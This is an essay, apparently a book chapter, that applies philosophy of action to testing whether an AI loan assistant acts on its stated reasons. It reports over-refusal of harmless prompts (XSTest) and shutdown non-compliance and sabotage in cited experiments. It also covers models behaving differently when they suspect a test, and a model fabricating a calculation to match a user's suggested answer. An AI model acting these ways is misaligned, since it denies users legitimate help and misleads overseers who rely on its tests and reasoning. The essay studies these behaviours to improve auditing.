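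Alexander Bird objected in 1998 that something can block a response without changing B. In *Antidotes all the way down* (2004), he gives the example of someone who swallows arsenic after taking its antidote. The person may survive, although the arsenic is unchanged and still poisonous. Philosophers call such an interference an antidote or a mask. Lewis preferred to build the absence of the interference into the disposition, so that a glass in protective packing is disposed to break when struck *without the packing*. Bird doubts that we could list every possible antidote in advance. An engineer who defined a consideration's influence as its effect when nothing interferes would face the same problem.

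The hard rule is a mask because it blocks the model's approval but leaves the model unchanged, so the engineers can read the model's verdict before the rule runs. With a fink, the test changes the model's state, so examining that state during the test will not show what it was before. Bird notes that some cases fall in between. A bad-tempered man who takes a fast-acting sedative when provoked has a finkish temper, while one who bites his tongue is masking it, and it may be hard to tell which of these a man has done.

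### Networks that repair themselves

Lewis also described a glass with two possible bases for its fragility. It has one now, but if someone struck it, it would lose that one and immediately gain the other. It would break, but not because of the fragility it had before the blow. Something similar can happen when researchers disable part of a language model.

In 2022 Wang and colleagues reported "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. These attention heads contributed more to the output when other heads were disabled. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this compensation in a Google DeepMind model with seven billion parameters. They used 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured how much it raised the score of the model's preferred next word in an ordinary run, and how far that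 score fell when they replaced the layer's output with its outputs from 15 other prompts.

For most prompts and layers, disabling a layer lowered the preferred word's score by less than the layer's own contribution, even though removing a layer can also disrupt the layers after it. In one example, disabling the attention part of layer 18 made the attention part of layer 20 contribute much more than usual. Some late layers that normally lower the preferred word's score also lowered it less when the disabled layer was no longer raising it. These two effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70% of the lost score.

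McGrath and colleagues give a small model of the pattern. Let u be the input, x the part of the network that normally carries it, and f the backup:

y = x + f, where f = 0 if x = u, and f = u otherwise

In an ordinary run, x equals u, the backup adds nothing, and the output y is u. If someone sets x to zero, the backup supplies u and y stays the same, even though y came entirely from x in the ordinary run.

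Suppose "decline" leads "approve" by 1.5 points in the loan assistant, and one layer contributes 2 of those points because of the missed payments. If the engineers disabled the layer and nothing compensated, "approve" would lead by 0.5 and the chance of a refusal would fall from 82% to 38%. If later layers restored 70% of the lost 2 points, "decline" would still lead by 0.9 and the chance of a refusal would be 71%. An engineer who saw this drop of 11 percentage points would greatly underestimate the layer's effect in the original run.

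Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the DeepMind model had backups and was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may sometimes damage parts of a network and so reward robustness, but they call this conjecture.

The study described above covered one model and one kind of task. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, examined seven families of open models. In five of them, layers tended to undo part of what the previous layer had written. They measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposite. Between neighbouring layers it averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4. The pattern was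 absent early in training and strengthened as training went on.

To test whether a layer was responding to the one before it, researchers scaled the earlier layer's contribution to between zero and twice its normal size. The next layer's opposition rose and fell almost in proportion. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often pushed in the direction of what was missing, especially early in the network. They warn that such extreme changes put the model in states that don't occur in normal use, and that this compensation may be a separate mechanism from the opposition.

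Unlike Black, a layer that corrects its predecessor operates in every ordinary run, and removing the earlier layer leaves it less to correct. So a small drop after a removal shows neither that a backup took over nor that the removed part was unimportant. Correction may also hide the effects of weaker edits. Patrawala and colleagues note that researchers sometimes have to amplify an internal feature to ten times its highest observed value before a model's behavior changes, and suggest that correction by later layers may be one reason.

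A model can also restate a reason after it has been deleted from the model's written reasoning, as happened in the resampling experiments by Macar and colleagues. So if a tester deletes "the applicant has missed two payments" once, the assistant may write it again a sentence or two later.

### When the model recognises the test

When an assistant takes an altered file for an audit, the alteration works as a fink, and a short formula shows how far it can distort the result. Let r be the share of altered files that the assistant recognises, p its refusal rate when it does not recognise them, and q its refusal rate when it does. The engineers will measure

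(1 − r) × p + r × q

The assistant declines the applicant with missed payments and little debt 90% of the time. Without the missed payments, it would decline the same applicant 10% of the time, a difference of 80 points. Suppose it recognises 40% of the altered files. If it declines all of those, the engineers will measure a decline rate of 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 100%, or 46%, and the missed payments will seem to account for only 44 points. If it approves all of those, the engineers will measure 6%, and the missed payments will seem to account for 84 points.

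Models often suspect that they are being tested, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did in most of its runs in the sabotage experiment by Lynch and colleagues. Its rate of interference differed by only about eight percentage points between runs with and without that suspicion. By the formula given earlier for comparing rates, detecting a difference of that size would take about 560 runs of each kind, so we can't tell from 20 runs whether the suspicion mattered.

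The shutdown experiment by Rajamanoharan and Nanda also raises the question of whether an alteration changes how suspicious a model is. With an advance warning, Gemini 2.5 Pro had far fewer non-compliant runs, but in those runs it speculated far more often that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. The figures imply that it speculated this way in 31% to 38% of all runs without the warning and 14% to 98% with it, so the warning may have raised or lowered the rate. The figures also count only the suspicions that the model wrote down.

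If the whole set-up looks artificial, the assistant may suspect that both the original and altered files are tests. The comparison is then fair, but it shows how the assistant behaves in tests, which may differ from how it treats customers. If only the altered file looks artificial, the comparison is faulty. The engineers can check for this by showing the assistant each version in a separate run and asking how likely that version is to be a test. They can also avoid signs of editing by comparing real files that differ in one or two respects, as Mayne and colleagues did.

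### Switching the backup off

Frankfurt remarked that everything happened just as it would have without Black, which suggests removing Black and running the test again. If the engineers switch off the hard rule and then remove the missed payments, the model approves the first applicant, which shows that its original verdict depended on the missed payments.

One could object that the engineers have tested a different system from the one the bank uses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Choi and Gundersen similarly hold that a glass in protective packing is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without the packing. Handfield and Bird argue in *Dispositions, Rules, and Finks* that if an agent has fairly permanent dispositions of its own that interfere with following a rule, we cannot treat it as having a straightforward disposition to follow the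 rule, merely masked by the others. By similar reasoning, an assistant that always runs with the hard rule is simply disposed to decline people with high debt.

The objection is right about whether the applicant would have got the loan with a clean payment record. She would not have, and testing that requires leaving the rule on. But a clerk who wants to know what produced this refusal needs to test with the rule off. The rule runs after the model and did nothing to this file, so switching it off doesn't change the original run.

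Backups inside a network are harder to separate. Engineers can disable one layer and hold the later ones at their original activations, much as Vaidyanathan and colleagues did with some later attention heads. But this combines activations that the model would never produce together, and it blocks the disabled layer's usual effects through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large effects on the output, but almost entirely through later layers. Holding only the backup fixed would be better, but engineers would have to identify it first. McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the same heads take over from one prompt to the next.

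The assistant's suspicion that it is being tested is even harder to remove. The engineers could tell the assistant that the file is real, but this adds a new consideration, and the assistant may not believe them.

### Inspecting the process that ran

The alternative is to leave the backup in place and examine what happened in the original run. Fischer recommends this for moral responsibility, which he thinks depends on the actual sequence of events that led to the action and not on whether the agent could have done otherwise. Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of reasons-responsiveness builds on this idea by holding fixed the process that produced the action. Heering (2020), in *Actual Control*, goes further and argues that an action can be a response to a reason if the reason explains it in the right way, even if one would occur without the other in different circumstances. If he is right,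 an unchanged choice in a but-for test doesn't show that the stated reason was false. But the engineers would still have to find out which explanation is the right one.

With the hard rule, the engineers can tell from the log which mechanism produced the choice. Inside a network, they can measure each layer's contribution to the word "decline" during the ordinary run, as McGrath and colleagues did before they disabled anything. This can show that one layer contributed a lot and its backup contributed little. The measurement is not conclusive, because Patrawala and colleagues found that the next layer often removes part of what a layer writes, so a contribution that looks important at one point may never reach the answer. The engineers can still use it to choose which layer to alter and which later parts to hold at their ordinary values during the test.

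Inspection is easiest when the agent doesn't know about the backup. Frankfurt's Jones doesn't know about Black, so Black can't be among his reasons. If Jones hears the threat, he might act on it, on his own reasons or on both. The bank's engineers should therefore check whether the assistant's instructions mention the hard rule. If the instructions say that the bank automatically declines applicants with high debt, the model may decline them for that reason before the rule takes effect, and the log will show only that the rule did nothing.

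## Influence that is not a reason

A consideration can cause what an agent does, with no backup that would have caused it anyway, and still not be the reason the agent acted on. In Davidson's example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought unnerves him so badly that his hands loosen and the other man falls, though the climber never chose to let go.

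The climber's wish caused his fall, and without it he would have stayed calm and kept his hold. The wish also favours letting go. So the case meets both of Davidson's conditions for acting on a reason, and the but-for test gives a positive result. Yet the climber did not let go for that reason, or even intentionally. Davidson concluded that a reason must cause the action "in the right way", a requirement that excludes deviant causal chains like this one.

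Keil's *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* sorts such chains by where they go wrong. In one case, a gunman misses his victim, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman still fired at the victim intentionally, and the chain went wrong only after that. In the climber's case, the chain goes wrong between the wish and the movement, so there is no intentional action. The loan assistant's case is closer to the climber's, because the assistant's whole act is to write a recommendation, and the question is what happens between reading the file and writing "decline".

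### Three accounts of the right way

Christopher Peacocke proposed in 1979 that the action must be sensitive to the content of the mental state that causes it, a condition he called differential explanation. Roughly, the details of what the agent does must vary with the details of what she intends. A driver who means to turn the wheel slightly turns it slightly, and if she had meant to turn it further, or the other way, she would have done that. The climber fails this condition. If he had wished to loosen his grip only a little, or with only his left hand, he would have been just as nervous and his hands would have slipped in the same way.

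McDonnell, in *The Deviance in Deviant Causal Chains*, reaches a similar diagnosis with an idea from Stephen Yablo. Sophie the pigeon pecks at anything red. If she pecks at a scarlet triangle, it is misleading to say that the scarlet made her do it, because crimson would have worked as well. The proportional cause is the redness, which is just specific enough to produce the peck. The climber's thought about the rope is like the scarlet. The idea of harming someone unnerved him, and anything else that made him equally nervous would have loosened his hands too. One worry is that this standard would make many ordinary causal claims false, such as the claim that hemlock killed Socrates, since other poisons would have done the same. McDonnell answers that a theory of action can require proportional causes without claiming that all causes are proportional.

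The standing objection to Peacocke's account comes from his own example, in which a neurophysiologist reads a patient's intentions from her brain and stimulates her nerves so that her body does exactly what she intended. Her movements follow the content of her intentions in every detail, but they seem to be the neurophysiologist's doing. Peacocke responded by ruling out any causal chain that passes through another person's intentions. *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* objects that this is arbitrary and would also exclude harmless cases. If an assistant merely holds two wires together so that the patient's nerve signals can get through, the chain also passes through someone else's intentional action, but the movements are plainly still the patient's own.

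Other accounts require guidance. Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, traces the trouble partly to mental causes that play a "merely ballistic role", starting the movement but having no further part in it. Most defenders of the causal theory now hold that an intention must also sustain and steer the action. John Bishop added that any feedback about the movement must return to the agent's own brain. This condition excludes the case of the neurophysiologist, who keeps the feedback to himself, and allows that of the man holding the wires. But *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* points out that the neurophysiologist could also pass the feedback to the patient. The case would then meet Bishop's conditions, but the movement would not obviously be her action. *Reasons and Action Explanation* holds that this difficulty faces any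 theory of action, causal or not, and that each must explain how the agent herself is guided by her reasons.

Guidance is also hard to apply to the loan assistant. If it gives its verdict in one word, it has no chance to correct itself along the way. When it writes out its reasoning, we can check more, such as whether it returns to the file after a mistaken step.

The remaining proposal is that the agent must take the consideration as a reason. Schlosser defends this in *Taking Something as a Reason for Action* without requiring deliberation. When Pete sees thick clouds and picks up an umbrella out of habit, it is still natural to say that he took the look of the sky as his reason. Subliminal influences, by contrast, are only explanatory reasons. Singh gives a fuller definition in *Acting and Believing Under the Guise of Normative Reasons*, on which a proposition is someone's reason for acting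 when she represents it as a normative reason and this representation explains her action "in the right way". This definition still relies on the phrase that needed explaining. Singh needs the phrase because the climber may well see the relief from the weight as counting in favour of letting go, and that may be what unnerves him.

Davidson thought that nobody would be able to specify the right way for a reason to cause an action. Keil defends him, and compares deviant causal chains to the side effects of a medicine, which differ from its main effect only in that we don't want them. But a bank only needs evidence that rules out the wrong routes that are likely in a language model, not a definition that covers every imaginable case. Peacocke's condition looks the most useful of the three for this, because engineers can vary the content of a file and see what changes.

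In *Bending it Like Beckham*, Schlosser requires that a mental state cause an action in virtue of its content. Torbjörn Tännsjö had objected that when he kicks a ball, many movements of his legs are not responses to his wish to kick it. Schlosser replied that only the kick as a whole has to respond to the intention, and that the motor system can handle its smaller parts. Similarly, a test should check whether the assistant's recommendation tracks the missed payments, not whether every number inside the assistant does.

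### Words that work without their content

A line in a file can affect a language model in ways that have little to do with the line's content. Training may have linked the word "missed" to refusals, regardless of what was missed. The line also lengthens the file and shifts the text after it, and it may make the file sound more negative. Any of these effects could turn an approval into a refusal, just as the climber's wish led to a fall by causing nervousness.

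*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) collects harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Some models refused to answer, apparently because of words like "kill". The collection also contains unsafe questions, so a model can't do well by answering everything.

Irrelevant text can also cause errors. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev and colleagues (2025) added sentences to mathematics problems. One unrelated sentence, which stated that cats sleep for most of their lives, more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The sleeping habits of cats can't sensibly be called the model's reason for that answer. They also tried asking whether the answer might be around 175. That suggestion bears on the problem, however unhelpfully, and a model that moved towards 175 might have been using it. Both additions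 raise the error rate, so counting errors alone would not distinguish them.

Formatting and tone are harder to classify. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages to language models by adding typing errors, extra white space, or uncertain or dramatic phrasing, while keeping the medical facts. The models became more likely to advise patients to manage their condition at home. Extra spaces are no evidence about an illness, but a hesitant tone might be, since people who are unsure of their symptoms may have milder ones. A further test would be needed to find out whether the model treats tone as information or merely reacts to the style.

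### Varying degree, direction and wording

Peacocke's condition suggests such a test. If the assistant is using the content of "two missed payments", its recommendation should depend on how many payments the applicant missed and whether the record is bad or good, but not on the choice of words.

Two hypothetical assistants assess the applicant with missed payments and little debt. The reader responds to what the line about missed payments reports, and the spotter responds to the word "missed". Both decline this applicant 90% of the time, and 10% of the time when the engineers delete the line, so the but-for test doesn't distinguish them. The engineers then replace the line with others and get the following invented results.

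| Line in the file | Reader declines | Spotter declines |
|---|---|---|
| "One missed payment" | 60% | 90% |
| "Two missed payments" | 90% | 90% |
| "Six missed payments" | 99% | 90% |
| "No missed payments" | 10% | 90% |
| "Failed to pay in March and in June" | 90% | 10% |
| "Two missed phone calls" | 10% | 90% |

The top three lines vary the degree, and only the reader's rate rises with the number. "No missed payments" reverses the direction of the evidence but keeps the word "missed". A stronger version would record evidence in the applicant's favour, such as six instalments paid early, which ought to push the reader's rate below 10%. The last two lines separate wording from content. One states the same facts in different words, and the other keeps the word "missed" but changes what was missed.

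Most real systems will probably fall between these two. Suppose rewording the line lowers the refusal rate from 90% to 60%, while deleting it lowers the rate to 10%. Then 50 of the line's 80 percentage points of effect remain after the rewording, and 30 depend on the original phrase. The assistant seems to be responding largely, but not only, to the content. Testing several rewordings is better than testing one, because part of the change could come from the new phrase. For example, "failed to pay" may sound harsher than "missed".

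In the degree part of the test, the step from 90% to 99% is smaller in percentage points than the step from 60% to 90%, but larger in log-odds. Rates of 60%, 90% and 99% have log-odds of about 0.4, 2.2 and 4.6, so the steps are 1.8 and 2.4. By the formula given earlier for comparing two rates, the engineers would need nearly 100 runs of each version to detect the step from 90% to 99%.

A flat response is not always a bad sign either. If the bank's instructions tell the assistant to decline anyone with two or more missed payments, it should treat two and six alike, and the informative comparison is between one and two. The engineers should work out from the instructions which pattern to expect before they run the test.

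A system's output can also vary with the strength of a reason by accident. If the file lists each missed payment on its own line, a file with six is longer than a file with two, so an assistant that reacted to length would seem to be counting payments. The engineers could remove that difference by adding neutral lines to the shorter file. The assistant might also react to any larger number, which the engineers could check by changing a figure with no bearing on credit, such as a form number.

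The neurophysiologist case has a counterpart here too. Suppose the bank uses one model to summarise the file and a second model to decide from the summary. The final recommendation might follow the number of missed payments, reverse when the record is good, and stay the same when the wording changes, even though the second model never saw the payments. If the summary reads only "high risk", the second model acted on that phrase, and the missed payments were at most the first model's reason for writing it. Whether the two models together acted on the missed payments depends on whether we treat them as a single system, as *Agential Systems and Basic Causal Deviance* treats the patient and the neurophysiologist. The engineers can avoid this dispute by reporting what each model received and testing each separately.

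In the table above, the reader's pattern shows that the content of the line shaped the recommendation, which Schlosser and Singh would also expect of a system that took the missed payments as a reason. It doesn't show that the assistant regards the missed payments as counting in favour of refusal. The spotter's pattern is more decisive, because it is very hard to describe an assistant that refuses people over missed phone calls as acting on their payment record.

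### Tracing the route inside the model

If wrong routes are the problem, it seems sensible to examine the route directly. Mediation analysis, a statistical method, divides the effect of a change into the part that passes through an intermediate step and the part that does not. For the loan assistant, that step could be the activations at one layer that seem to encode the payment record.

Let x be the file with two missed payments and x′ the same file with a clean record. Let M(x) be the values those activations take when the model reads x, and let Y(x, m) be the log-odds of "decline" when the model reads x but the engineers set the activations to m. Then

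total effect = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x′, M(x′))

indirect effect = Y(x, M(x)) − Y(x, M(x′))

direct effect = Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x′))

With these definitions, the indirect and direct effects add up to the total effect. The engineers get the middle quantity, Y(x, M(x′)), by patching in the activations from the clean file.

In the applicant's case, the log-odds of refusal are 2.2 with the missed payments and −2.2 without them, a total effect of 4.4. Suppose the patch lowers them from 2.2 to −1.2 (a refusal rate of about 23%). The indirect effect is then 3.4 and the direct effect 1.0, so about three quarters of the influence passes through the activations the engineers chose. The remaining quarter either takes another route or reflects later layers partly undoing the patch's effect.

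This locates the influence but doesn't settle what those activations encode. They might encode the number of missed payments, or only the presence of the word "missed". To distinguish these, the engineers can use the lines in the table to run the wording test on this part of the model instead of the whole. If the layer encodes the number of missed payments, copying in activations from the file that reads "Failed to pay in March and in June" should leave the refusal rate unchanged, while copying them from the file about missed phone calls should lower it sharply. If the layer only detects the word, the results should be reversed.

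Patching works best when researchers already suspect where to look, and attribution graphs are meant to help when they don't. To make these graphs, researchers train a simpler replacement for parts of the model, which reproduces what those parts do with far fewer units active at a time. Many of these units, called features, respond to something a person can name, such as a particular number or a rhyme. The graph for a given prompt shows which features were active and how much each contributed to the others and to the next word.

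Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic used such graphs in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to find the cosine of 23,423, multiply it by five and round down, adding that they had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4, so the answer was 4. According to the graph, the model got the 0.8 by working backwards from the 4 in the prompt, using the coming multiplication by five, and not by calculating a cosine. On a comparable problem with the square root of 0.64, which the model could solve, the graph showed it computing the root.

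Nothing in the written steps shows this. The cosine, in radians, is about 0.755, so 0.8 looks like a rounded value (the correct final answer is 3). The planted-hint tests would show that a hint had changed the answer, but the graph also shows how, which matters for whether the hint was a reason. The model used the number in the hint in a way that fits what the number meant, so the hint did not act like the sentence about cats. If anything here moved the model in the relevant sense, it was the user's claim to have got 4, and the model supplied the cosine as a justification to fit that claim.

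The graph partly reflects the replacement model, which can differ from the original. Each graph covers a single prompt, and Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Whether looking inside is enough

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, doubt that this kind of evidence can show much on its own. They criticize the practice of finding an internal state, checking it against a list of features that beliefs or intentions should have, and concluding that the model has a belief or an intention. They argue that such checks are too coarse to exclude rival descriptions. A person can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might accept a client's story. An internal state labeled "true" would fit either description, and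 we tell acceptance from belief by watching what happens when the stakes or the evidence change.

Another worry is that researchers find the concepts they went looking for. In the work on the model trained on Othello moves, the results differed greatly depending on whether researchers labelled squares by colour or by whether they belonged to the player about to move. The loan assistant's engineers could easily make the same mistake by naming a feature "missed payments" when it responds to anything unfavourable about an applicant.

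Friedman and Duede also discuss a model writing a rhyming couplet. The model settles on "hat" as its final word, but "cat" continues to influence the line it writes. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this to count against calling the state an intention, since an intention should commit the agent to one option. Friedman and Duede reply that people who plan sensibly also keep a second option open and let it shape how they pursue the first. Both sides accept the same graph but interpret it differently. Similarly, a graph showing that both the missed payments and the debt influenced the assistant's refusal would leave open whether the assistant had two active reasons or one reason with a fallback.

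Friedman and Duede recommend starting with behavior in varied conditions, and they support this with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid interfering with one another. Scientists had studied this by applying signals to the whole fish. They learned only after watching the fish hunt that such signals are mostly communication, and that prey produce narrower ones. When they applied the narrower signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments had missed. For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the prompt, the available tools, the earlier conversation, and even the training.

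Friedman and Duede seem right to start with behavior. Without the table of reworded lines, an engineer who found a feature that fires on "two missed payments" could not tell whether it represented the payment record or only the wording. Their argument is less convincing as a reason to give internal evidence the smaller role. The weigher and the stopper had identical refusal rates on the same four files, and behavior that follows content perfectly can still be produced through a neurophysiologist's intervention. Friedman and Duede also accept that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. They claim only that interpretability research is not the largest part of the explanation, not that it is worthless.

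The cosine example shows how the two kinds of evidence can support each other. If Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards from the hint, it should give a cosine of about 0.6 when the user claims to have got 3, and about 0.4 when the user claims to have got 2. Anyone with access to the model can test this without looking inside it. If the cosine stayed near 0.8 whatever the user claimed, that would cast serious doubt on the graph's account of how the model reached its answer.

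## Reasons-responsiveness

The reworded lines showed whether the loan assistant followed the content of one consideration. They did not show how it would treat a good reason to decide the other way, such as proof that the payments were late because of the bank's own mistake. An assistant that would decline the loan whatever anyone added to the file is less responsive to reasons than one that would change its answer given such proof. Philosophers have studied this responsiveness closely because many of them think moral responsibility depends on it.

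### Guidance control

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give the most influential account in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. They call the control a person needs over an action to be responsible for it guidance control. A person has this control when the mechanism that produced the action is their own and responds to reasons in the right way. The mechanism is the process that led to the action, such as deliberation or habit.

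We test whether a mechanism responds to reasons by holding it fixed and imagining different reasons. Frankfurt's Jones could not have acted otherwise, because Black would have stepped in. But Jones's actual deliberation might have led him to a different decision if he had seen a good reason for one, so he can still have guidance control.

It is harder to say how responsive the mechanism must be. One answer is strong responsiveness, which requires that whenever the mechanism operates and there is sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent recognises that reason, chooses accordingly and acts on the choice. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* explains why Fischer and Ravizza reject this as a requirement. A shoplifter knows that stealing is wrong, feels no overwhelming urge to steal, and steals anyway. He ignored a sufficient reason not to steal, so his mechanism is not strongly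 responsive, but he is plainly to blame.

Weak responsiveness requires much less. With the mechanism held fixed, there need only be one possible situation in which the agent has sufficient reason to do otherwise, recognises it and does otherwise. Suppose a thief would stop only if a teenager were reading the novel *Ham on Rye* in the café next door, because he would treat that as a reason not to steal. He passes the test, but it seems wrong to hold him responsible on that basis. Fischer and Ravizza call this the problem of strange patterns.

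### Recognising reasons and acting on them

Their solution is to set different standards for receptivity, the capacity to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the capacity to act on them. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, illustrate receptivity with Eric, who is considering Super Bowl tickets at $1,000 each. He sees the price as a reason not to buy. If he would not also see a price of $1,001 or $5,000 as a reason, he has not grasped why the price matters.

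Fischer and Ravizza therefore require regular receptivity, meaning that the agent recognises reasons in a pattern that makes sense. They imagine a third party interviewing the agent about actual and hypothetical cases. The answers should show that the agent sees why one reason is stronger than another and understands that if one reason is sufficient, a stronger one must be too. The interviewer takes the agent's values and beliefs into account, but the pattern must also have some basis in reality.

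For reactivity they ask only for the weak standard. Their reason is that "reactivity is all of a piece": if a mechanism can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, it can react to any. The full requirement, which they call moderate responsiveness, is that with the same kind of mechanism operating,

- the agent would recognise reasons, some of them moral, in a pattern that someone who knew the agent's values and beliefs could understand
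- the agent would act on a sufficient reason to do otherwise in at least one possible situation

The ordinary shoplifter meets both conditions, as long as something, such as a guard at the door, would have stopped him. The *Ham on Rye* thief does not meet the first condition.

This is an account of responsibility, and it describes a capacity, not the reason that operated on one occasion. Amelie's deliberation may be moderately responsive to reasons whether she went to Chicago to see Carol or Steve. An assistant that responds well to reasons across thousands of files may still have declined one applicant because of the postcode. But the capacity is relevant to assessing a stated reason. If an assistant would still cite "two missed payments" after seeing proof that the applicant had paid on time, it is hard to believe that it treats missed payments as a reason.

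### Whether one reaction is enough

Alfred Mele objected that weak reactivity is too weak. He describes a man whose agoraphobia is so severe that he will not leave his house even for his daughter's wedding next door, although he sees that he has good reason to go. He would leave if the house were on fire. His mechanism therefore reacts to a reason in one possible situation, so on Fischer and Ravizza's account he may be responsible for missing the wedding, which seems harsh.

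A defender can reply that the fire would trigger a different mechanism, panic, so the man's escape would be no evidence about the process that kept him at home. Coates and Swenson treat a similar case differently. Marcia, who is depressed, breaks her promise to collect a friend from the airport. She would have left her flat to escape a fire or to collect a million dollars, and they attribute both responses to the same mechanism that kept her at home. They conclude that she is responsible to some degree, although they describe the standard she meets as especially low.

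They add that responsiveness comes in degrees. An agent is more reactive the less her situation would have to change before she acted on a sufficient reason to do otherwise. Thomas breaks the same promise because he wants to watch a film, and a smaller change would get him to the airport, so he deserves more blame. Michael McKenna instead suggests raising the minimum, so that the agent must react in more than one situation but not in as broad a pattern as regular receptivity requires. Degrees are more useful to a bank than either minimum, because a loan assistant that changes its answer only in extreme cases is a poor one, whether or not it is responsible for anything.

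### What makes it the same mechanism

The disagreement about the fire depends on what counts as the same mechanism. Coates and Swenson hold fixed Marcia's *depressed* practical reasoning. If we described the mechanism only as her practical reasoning, we could also consider situations in which she was well, and she would pass easily. If we described it in such detail that it could only lead her to stay at home, she could never pass. Critics object that there is no principled way to choose between descriptions, so the theory can give whatever verdict its user already favours.

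Fischer and Ravizza do not offer a general theory of mechanisms. They exclude descriptions that already imply the action, which rules out the most detailed one, and otherwise rely on which process it seems natural to pick out. This works well enough to distinguish deliberation from hypnosis, but it doesn't settle whether someone fleeing a fire is deliberating in the usual way.

### Whether unrealised possibilities matter

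Carolina Sartorio raised a different problem in her 2016 book *Causation and Free Will*. Fischer and Ravizza hold that responsibility depends on the actual sequence of events leading to the action, yet they define responsiveness by what would happen in other situations. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) describes her example. Frank shoots his enemy, Furt, out of revenge, but would have held back if Furt had had five children depending on him. Insensitive Frank shoots his own enemy for similar reasons, but would have fired even then. Neither victim has children, so the two choices seem to have the same kind of causal history. If only that history matters, it is unclear how one man can be responsible and the other not.

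Sartorio answers that the difference lies in the causal history, because absences can be causes. Frank shot Furt partly because Furt had no dependent children, while the absence of children played no part in Insensitive Frank's choice. On her view, an agent is sensitive to reasons when he acts on the absence of a suitably wide range of sufficient reasons to refrain, and perhaps also on the reasons he has.

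One objection is that treating absences as causes admits too many causes. If the absence of good films causes someone to stay at home for the weekend, so does the absence of violent intruders who would drive him out, and there seems to be no satisfactory way to count one as a cause but not the other. Franklin (2016), in a review of *Causation and Free Will*, adds that Sartorio infers the causal role of an absence from counterfactual dependence, although she has argued elsewhere that dependence isn't always enough for causation and does not say when it is.

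Franklin also thinks Sartorio's view of causes fits badly with Frankfurt's cases. She holds that a cause makes a difference in that its absence would not have caused the same effect. But in a Frankfurt case, the absence of the agent's reasons would have triggered the intervener, who would have caused the same choice. Sartorio replies that causation does not always pass along a chain, so the absence would not itself have caused the choice. Franklin compares the absence to lighting a fuse that sets off a bomb, since the person who lights the fuse surely causes the explosion.

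Randolph Clarke has also criticised the appeal to absences, and Sartorio has replied. In her later work she accepts that counterfactual facts can belong to the actual sequence if they help to ground it. This brings her closer to Fischer and Ravizza, who never excluded dispositions from the actual sequence. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* keeps the original account and defends it with Lewis's view that to explain an event is to give information about its causal history. The fact that Frank would have spared a father of five is information about the process that led him to shoot, even though he had no occasion to use that capacity.

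Both views lead to the same experiment on the loan assistant. To learn whether the lack of savings helped cause a refusal, the engineers add savings to the file and run it again. Sartorio's version is closer to what an applicant wants to know, because it explains her particular refusal instead of describing a general capacity. On this view, the assistant declined her because she had missed payments and nothing in the file made up for them. That explanation would be false of an assistant that ignores savings, even if it declined her in the same words.

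### Scoring recognition and action separately

The engineers can turn moderate responsiveness into a test. They start with the applicant who has missed payments and little debt, and suppose that the bank's instructions allow savings to make up for a poor payment record. They then add different amounts of savings. In one set of runs, the assistant makes its recommendation as usual. In another, they ask it whether the savings are a sufficient reason to approve, which is a version of Fischer and Ravizza's interview. The runs are separate so that one answer can't influence the other. The table gives invented results for two assistants, the stickler and the oddball.

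| Savings, as a share of the loan | Stickler rates them sufficient | Stickler approves | Oddball rates them sufficient | Oddball approves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 10% | 2% | 10% |
| Half | 30% | 10% | 85% | 80% |
| All | 90% | 12% | 10% | 15% |
| Twice | 98% | 45% | 90% | 85% |

The stickler recognises reasons in a sensible pattern but rarely acts on them. It satisfies moderate responsiveness because it reacts when the savings are large enough, but it still refuses 88% of the time when they cover the whole loan. The oddball acts on whatever reasons it recognises, but it accepts savings worth half the loan and rejects savings worth all of it, which makes no sense. A but-for test that added only the smaller sum would have made the oddball look much better than the stickler, because its approvals would have risen by 70 points and the stickler's would not have risen at all.

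Because the assistants sample their answers at random, we should count a reaction only when adding the reason raises the rate of approval. Both assistants approve 10% of the time with no savings in the file, so each will approve sooner or later, whatever the file contains. If one approval in one possible run were enough, every assistant that samples its answers would count as reactive.

It is also doubtful that a language model able to react to one reason to decide differently can react to any such reason. The stickler might respond to an applicant's savings but never to a letter showing that the applicant was in hospital when the payments fell due. The engineers should therefore test several kinds of reason, including further reasons to refuse, and add irrelevant lines as placebos.

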